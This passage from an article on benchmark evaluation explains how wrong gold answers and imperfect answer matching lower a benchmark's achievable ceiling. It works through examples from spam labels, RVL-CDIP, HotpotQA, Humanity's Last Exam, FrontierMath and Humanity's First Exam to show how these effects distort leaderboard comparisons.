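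### What the sorting misses

Some wrong gold answers aren't counted among the failures, because the person in the trial made the same mistake as the question writer and got the point. Cormack and Kołcz's data can be used to estimate how often this happens with spam. They had three labels for each of 80,476 emails, two from ordinary web users and a more careful one from the organisers of a spam-filtering evaluation. For this estimate, one user's label serves as the key, the other user's as the response, and the organisers' as the truth.

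The key is then wrong on 5,535 emails. On 4,068 of these, the second user disagreed with the key, so an auditor who read the failures would find them. On the other 1,467, both users made the same mistake. The auditor would miss 27% of the wrong labels and put the ceiling at 94.9% instead of 93.1%. If the two users' mistakes had been independent, the auditor would have missed only about 7%. The overlap should be smaller on HotpotQA, where two people can be wrong in different ways, but it may not be negligible.

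*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) warns that ceilings calculated from how consistently people grade essays have the same problem. If the graders are biased in the same direction, averaging their grades doesn't remove the bias, and the real ceiling may be lower than the estimate.

The remedy is to check successes as well as failures. In the invented trial, the researchers could check all 82 successes. If three had wrong gold answers, the ceiling would fall from about 87% to about 84%. In a larger trial, they could check a random sample and scale up the result. Checking only 40 of the 82 would be risky, because if four were faulty, the sample would miss all four about 6% of the time.

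*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, uses this kind of weighting. A listener checked 197 clips and found the labels right on 99.3% of those where two sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% of those where they disagreed. Clips with disagreement make up 37.7% of the test set, so the weighted accuracy of the labels is 97.1%, which is the paper's estimated ceiling.

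A failure can also have two causes, as when someone misreads a paragraph on a question whose gold answer is wrong. Cao and colleagues' error analysis of ProbTree lists a single cause for each failure, and in a trial that does the same, the sorter has to choose one. If the sorter chooses "human mistake", the estimated ceiling is one point too high, because a perfect answerer would have lost that point too. If this happened on two of the five human mistakes in the trial, the ceiling would be about 85%. Sorters should record every cause and count a failure as a human mistake only if a correct answer could have scored.

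A sorter who knows which answer is the gold answer may give it the benefit of the doubt. This would turn some faulty items into human mistakes and raise the estimated ceiling. For blind sorting, the researchers show the two answers in random order, without saying which is which, along with the question and the full paragraphs. The sorter judges whether each answer is right and whether the two mean the same thing. A fixed rule then assigns the main cause:

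| Gold answer | Person's answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Human mistake |
| Right | Right, with the same meaning | Failed match |
| Right | Right, with a different meaning | Faulty item |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | Faulty item |

Blind sorters still make mistakes, and they probably make more on failures than on ordinary questions. In the spam data, the second user mislabelled about 7% of all emails but 27% of those the first user had got wrong. *TamilEOT*'s listener was wrong about three clips. All seven labellers had disagreed with the listener on these, and listening again confirmed that the labellers were right.

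Having several people review suspicious labels is safer than relying on one. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers independently review suspicious labels in a benchmark about which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, and required two of the three to agree. On hard items, though, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so a label chosen by two votes out of three can still be uncertain.

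Finally, some questions cannot be split cleanly into sub-tasks. If the researchers leave these out, the trial measures only the rest. Suppose they had drawn 110 questions and dropped ten before starting. A perfect answerer might get credit for all ten or for none, so the ceiling for the full 110 could be anywhere from 79% to 88%, even before allowing for sampling error.

Keeping these questions causes a different problem: a sorter may judge a question faulty when the real fault is in how it was split. The question about the football game with an animal race was sound, but nobody could answer its first part alone. The researchers can give each such question, unsplit and with all its paragraphs, to someone new. If that person reaches the gold answer, the split caused the failure, and the point should be counted in the ceiling.

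### Scores above the ceiling

A system can score above $C$ by matching the key where a perfect answerer wouldn't. Let $m_s$ be the system's chance of matching the key on a faulty item and $m$ the perfect answerer's. If the matcher treats both alike on sound questions, the difference between the system's score and the ceiling is

$$S-C=e\,(m_s-m)-(1-e)(1-a)(r-f).$$

The first part is what the system gains by reproducing the key's errors, and the second is what it loses through its own errors. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 90.8%, suppose a system matches the key on 90% of the faulty items and answers 96% of the sound questions correctly, and the matcher accepts 2% of wrong responses. The system then scores 91.2%, slightly more than an answerer who is never wrong.

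The excess is far larger on RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach found faulty labels on 4,317 of the 40,000 test pages, including 640 that fit more than one category. If a perfect answerer matched the label on half of those 640 and on none of the other faulty pages, the ceiling would be 90%. The best reported score, from a model called LayoutLLM, is 98.8%, or 480 misses. LayoutLLM must therefore have matched the label on at least 3,837 of the 4,317 faulty pages, or 89%.

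Larson and Leach measured this directly on another model, LayoutLMv3, which they had trained on the original labels. On the 1,166 mislabelled test pages whose labels they could correct, it gave the original wrong label 75.8% of the time and the right one 15.7%. Many of the labelling errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. For example, 84% of the pages wrongly labelled as letters that the reviewers corrected were memos.

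The pages also have identification codes from the lawsuits, and pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label. A program given only features of the codes predicted the stored label 69% of the time. Erasing the codes lowered image models' scores by 12 to 18 points on pages whose labels the reviewers couldn't confirm or correct, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. The models used the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the page itself didn't support.

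HotpotQA has no such codes, but the same crowdsourcing project produced its training and test questions. A system can learn the writers' habits, including bad ones, from the training questions and apply them to the test questions. One possible example is the reward model that agreed with most of the preference labels Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong.

Training on the test itself is the more direct way to score above the ceiling, because a system that memorised the entire answer key, errors included, would score 100% whatever the ceiling was. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the first.

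Re-marking the same responses against a corrected key can detect this. A system that works from the content of each question should gain points, while one that has learned the key's errors gains little or loses points. When Larson and Leach corrected the RVL-CDIP test labels and removed the pages they couldn't correct, LayoutLMv3's score fell by 0.2 points. Jev, a model never trained on RVL-CDIP, gained 6.4 points on the same page images.

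In Philippov and colleagues' study, the score of a model called Glite LENS rose from 87.4 to 90.5 after the lexicographers corrected the answer key, so the model wasn't mainly repeating the old key's errors. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because one of the models that helped with the corrections had also supplied labels for training Glite LENS.

A score above the ceiling can also mean that the ceiling estimate is wrong, perhaps because the sorters rejected sound gold answers or the sample had unusually many faulty items. *SoK* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for classifying encrypted internet traffic, calculates a ceiling from the information that a classifier is supposed to use. It treats a higher score as a sign that some assumption has failed rather than as an accusation against the developers.

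A score below the ceiling can still include points gained by reproducing errors in the answer key. If the system in the earlier example had answered only 85% of the sound questions correctly, it would have scored 81.6%, well under the ceiling of 90.8%. Of those 81.6 points, 3.9 would still come from matching the key on faulty items more often than a perfect answerer would.

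## What a leaderboard gap means when the ceiling is below 100%

People use leaderboards to judge which of two systems is better, whether a system has overtaken humans, or how much room is left for improvement. Faulty items and failed matches affect each comparison differently.

### The gap between two systems

The score formula from the previous section applies to each system separately. If the matcher treats systems A and B alike, so that $r$ and $f$ are the same for both, subtracting one score from the other gives

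$$S_A-S_B=(1-e)(r-f)(a_A-a_B)+e\,(m_A-m_B).$$

The first part is the true difference in accuracy multiplied by $(1-e)(r-f)$. If 6% of the questions are faulty and the matcher accepts 95% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones, this factor is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88. A system that is really five points better therefore leads by 4.4 points. This shrinks the better system's lead slightly but can't put the worse system ahead.

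The second part can, because it depends on how often each system matches the key on faulty items. On the same benchmark, suppose that system B has picked up more of the key's mistakes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on sound questions | 92% | 91% |
| Matches the key on faulty items | 20% | 40% |
| Expected score | 83.4% | 83.7% |

System B scores higher although it answers fewer of the sound questions correctly. With these error rates, a one-point lead in accuracy on the sound questions disappears if the other system matches the answer key on faulty questions about 15 percentage points more often. If a quarter of the questions were faulty, a difference of about three points would be enough.

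Differences of that size occur. On items whose labels Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, the reward model they singled out matched the label 40 percentage points more often than its peers did. On a benchmark with 6% faulty items, that would add 2.4 points to its score, enough to cancel most of a rival's true lead of 2.7 points.

The matcher may also accept correct responses from one system more often than from the other. Suppose both systems are right on 90% of the sound questions, but the matcher accepts 95% of the first system's correct responses and only 90% of the second's, because the second writes longer answers. The first system then leads by 4.2 points, although the two are equally accurate.

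### Sampling error and comparing question by question

Even with a perfect key, a small gap can be due to which questions happened to be in the test. If two systems both score about $p$ on separate random samples of $n$ questions, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If two systems' scores are treated as independent and both are near 90%, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is 3.7 points with 500 questions and 1 point with 7,405, the size of HotpotQA's test sets. A two-point lead on a 500-question benchmark is well within that margin.

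But systems on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question is more precise. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, so only the questions on which exactly one is right matter. If $d$ is the share of such questions, the margin for a small difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Two systems with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would differ on 18% of the questions, which gives the same margin as before. In practice, systems tend to fail on the same hard questions, so $d$ is smaller. If they differ on 6%, the margin with 500 questions falls from 3.7 points to 2.1.

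Suppose one system gets 455 of 500 questions right and another gets 445. Judging from the totals alone, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the first system is better is stronger if the two differed on only 20 questions and the first was right on 15 of them. Two equally good systems would split 20 such questions at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. This calculation requires each system's result on every question, which many leaderboards don't publish.

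Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the answer key. System B's false lead of 0.3 points would be too small to detect in a test of 500 questions. In a test of a million questions with the same share of faulty items, the margin of error would be about 0.1 points, so the lead would be statistically significant even though it is false.

### The gap between a system and people

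Whether a model outscores people can depend on which human score is used. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues trained a model on all of 2WikiMultihopQA, and it scored 87.7 F1. That is 4.5 points above their human score of 83.2, which comes from majority answers, but 1.3 points below their best-of-three upper bound of 89.0.

The human sample was also too small to show whether the human and model scores really differ. With 125 questions, a score of 83.2 has a margin of about 6.5 points either way, so the human score on the full dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 90, a range that includes the model's score. The model's margin is much smaller because it answered thousands of questions, but the uncertainty in the human score still limits the comparison.

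The model also had the advantage of training on about 167,000 questions with their gold answers, while the workers had only instructions and a qualifying round. When Trivedi and colleagues trained their models on 20,000 of the questions, the best one scored 79.8, below the human score. The additional questions may have taught the fully trained model to read better, to word its answers more like the gold answers, or both.

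Differences in how answers are worded can reverse a comparison between people and a system. Suppose 6% of the questions are faulty, and neither people nor the system ever match the key on them. On the remaining questions, people answer 95% correctly and the system 92%. If the matcher accepts 85% of the people's correct answers and 95% of the system's, people score 75.9% and the system 82.2%, so the system appears to be six points ahead although it makes more mistakes.

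Some gaps are large enough that the choice of human number doesn't matter. On MuSiQue, the best model in Trivedi and colleagues' main comparison scored 49.8 F1, which was 28 points below the human score and 39 below the upper bound. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so people were clearly better than those models at matching the answer key.

### The gap between a system and the ceiling

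Measuring progress against a score of 100% makes improvements look smaller than they are when the ceiling is lower. If 6% of the questions are faulty, nobody's answers match the answer key on those, and the matcher accepts 95% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 89.3%. Suppose a new system raises the best score from 84% to 87%. That gain is 3 of the 16 points between the old score and 100%, or 19%. But the old system was wrong on 6.0% of the sound questions and the new one is wrong on 2.6%, so it makes fewer than half as many real mistakes.

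In the same calculation for HotpotQA, headroom depends heavily on how often exact match (EM) accepts correct answers. If it accepts 77% of them, as it did for the T5 model, the ceiling is roughly 74%, only about one point above Beam Retrieval's EM of 72.69. If it accepts 85%, the ceiling is about 81% and the headroom is nearly nine points. Nobody has measured the acceptance rate for Beam Retrieval's answers, so either estimate could be closer to the truth.

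### Saturation without a known ceiling

When the best systems approach the ceiling, a benchmark can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026) studied this in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, chosen mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models can't be reliably distinguished and their scores are approaching the highest that seems reachable. They call it stagnated if the top models can't be reliably distinguished but their scores aren't approaching that limit.

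Their saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S_{\text{index}}=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right],\qquad SE_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}.$$

Here $SE_\Delta$ is their estimate of the sampling error in the difference. The index is 1 if the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count values of at least 0.7 as high saturation, which means the fifth-best model scores within about 0.6 standard errors of the best. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this threshold, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

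The ordinary formula for sampling error divides by $n$, the number of questions, whereas this one divides by the square root of $n$. Akhtar and colleagues made the change so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated merely because their sampling errors were tiny. On a benchmark with 7,405 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88% give an index of 0.84, which is high saturation. The ordinary formula would give an index of practically zero, because two points is a clear difference on a test that large.

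Under other settings, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same, but only 18% to 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29. The index also treats the models' scores as independent, so it may miss differences that a question-by-question comparison would detect.

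Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% counted as saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, which partly follows from the saturation formula, since more questions mean a smaller sampling error. Keeping the test answers private made no detectable difference, although only four of the benchmarks did so.

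Akhtar and colleagues use the best score any model has achieved as the ceiling, instead of human scores, because many benchmarks lack human scores and researchers measure them inconsistently. They also point out that models can outscore people and still differ from one another. These are good reasons, and a human score isn't a ceiling anyway.

This avoids collecting new data, but it can't replace an estimate of the ceiling. The best model is always at the best observed score, so models clustered around 40% get a high index just as models clustered around 95% do. The index doesn't show whether the models have answered all the sound questions correctly or are all failing the same difficult ones. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are difficult to tell apart without good estimates of the ceiling.

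They mention SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, as a case where the evaluation itself contributed to a plateau. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. The best observed score can also be above the real ceiling, as LayoutLLM's 98.8% on RVL-CDIP probably is. The index is useful for deciding whether a leaderboard can still rank the top models. If it can't, finding out why requires an audit of the answer key and the matcher.

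### Whether corrections change the ranking

Correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised every model's score but hardly changed their order. Among the seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested, with scores averaged over five attempts at each question, the order stayed the same except that a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking became a difference of 0.6 points, too small to mean much. The gaps between models changed more:

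| Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro over Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 over Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro over Grok 4.1 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

By the formula for the difference between two systems, every gap would widen if the faulty questions were removed, or if the repaired ones separated the models as well as the others do. But the repaired questions separated the models less. The seven models scored between 43% and 52% on the changed questions after the repairs, and between 29% and 48% on the whole exam.

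GPT-5.2 caught up with Claude Opus 4.6 because of the changed questions, about a quarter of the set. Before the repairs, Claude was 5.6 points ahead on these questions, which added about 1.5 points to its lead on the whole exam. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 was 2.3 points ahead on them, so Claude's overall lead lost those 1.5 points and another 0.6. Claude's earlier advantage doesn't necessarily mean it had learned wrong answers, because some of the changed questions had faulty wording but a correct gold answer.

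On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, with a lead of 2.3 points. There are at most about 650 of these questions, so the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about five points if their answers were independent. Averaging five attempts and comparing the models question by question would reduce that margin, but the lead is still weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is the best of the seven models on these questions.

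Other corrections have changed rankings. Land and Bikel cite audits by Northcutt and colleagues and by Gema and colleagues as evidence that label errors can affect the order of systems. Marking the same answers again can have an even larger effect. In Kamalloo and colleagues' ranking, human marking moved InstructGPT from near the bottom to the top. A rare error that mostly affects one system can change the order more than a common error that affects all systems about equally.

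### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. The hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and scores one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors in the statement, the answer or the checking program. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that existing models could solve at most 70% of the problems, allowed a conservative 10% for errors, and concluded that the other 20% were probably too hard for those models.

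The error rate turned out to be much higher than 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before Epoch released corrected scores. The new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. With 42% in place of 10%, the earlier calculation would put minus 12% of the problems out of reach, which is impossible, so either the 70% was too high or models could get credit on some of the problems with errors.

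Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another seven. If a perfect answerer couldn't have got credit for any of those 19, the old version's ceiling was 62%. It was probably higher, because some errors may not have affected the answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, which is 62 points below 100% but may have been as little as 24 points below the ceiling.

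Errors in the old version sometimes lowered only the strongest models' scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found a grading fault in one problem in January 2026. The models that had solved it were GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort levels, so the fault had understated their lead. Epoch also corrected the statement of another problem and reran it on every model that had scored over 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one version of GPT-5.2 solved it.

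量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%. The revised tier has 43 problems. Two are public and the other 41 count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41.

The corrections explain only part of the rise from 38% to 97.6%. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 problems that counted in the old version. Even if it had missed all seven of the removed problems and had also got all 12 corrected problems right, it would have scored only 30 out of 41, or 73%. Apart from luck between runs, at least 24 points of the rise therefore reflect a better model.

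GPT-6 Astra also solved the tier's last unsolved problem. Every problem now has at least one model answer that matches the key, so the ceiling is probably close to 100%. The exception would be a wrong answer in the key that models also reach, which an AI-assisted review could easily miss.

A test with 41 problems can't distinguish models with similar scores. If one model solves everything another solves plus five more, it leads by 12 points. But when two equally good models differ on five problems, all five favor the same model about 6% of the time. A lead of six problems, or nearly 15 points, would fall below the usual 5% threshold. GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the old version show how much scores can vary on so few problems. It solved seven of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 11 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Leaked answers would have produced a gap in the opposite direction. If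 the two sets were equally hard for the model, a split at least this uneven would have about a 7% chance of occurring, according to an exact test.

### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers can also make a nearly saturated test more informative by changing what counts as success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

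Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a model's failure would look absurd. Selecting questions that models get wrong can raise the share with errors in the answer key, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, but almost anyone can check the answers to these questions.

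Of the 18 models tested, the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. With 544 questions, the sampling margin on a difference is about two points, so these scores barely separate the five. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variations in a question family, the five's average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. With 136 families, the margin on a difference between two models is about eight points, so the best and worst of the five probably do differ, but most of the models between them can't be ranked with confidence.

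Under this rule, a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 89% of the time. One wrong gold answer also makes a whole family impossible to pass. If 2% of the 544 questions were faulty, each in a different family, that would rule out 11 of the 136 families and lower the ceiling to about 92%.

That is almost exactly GPT-6.2 Astra's score, but the models' other results make it unlikely that faulty questions account for nearly everything it missed. The top five models all reached 100% on a looser measure that counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, which suggests that they could solve the tasks but didn't do so every time. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.
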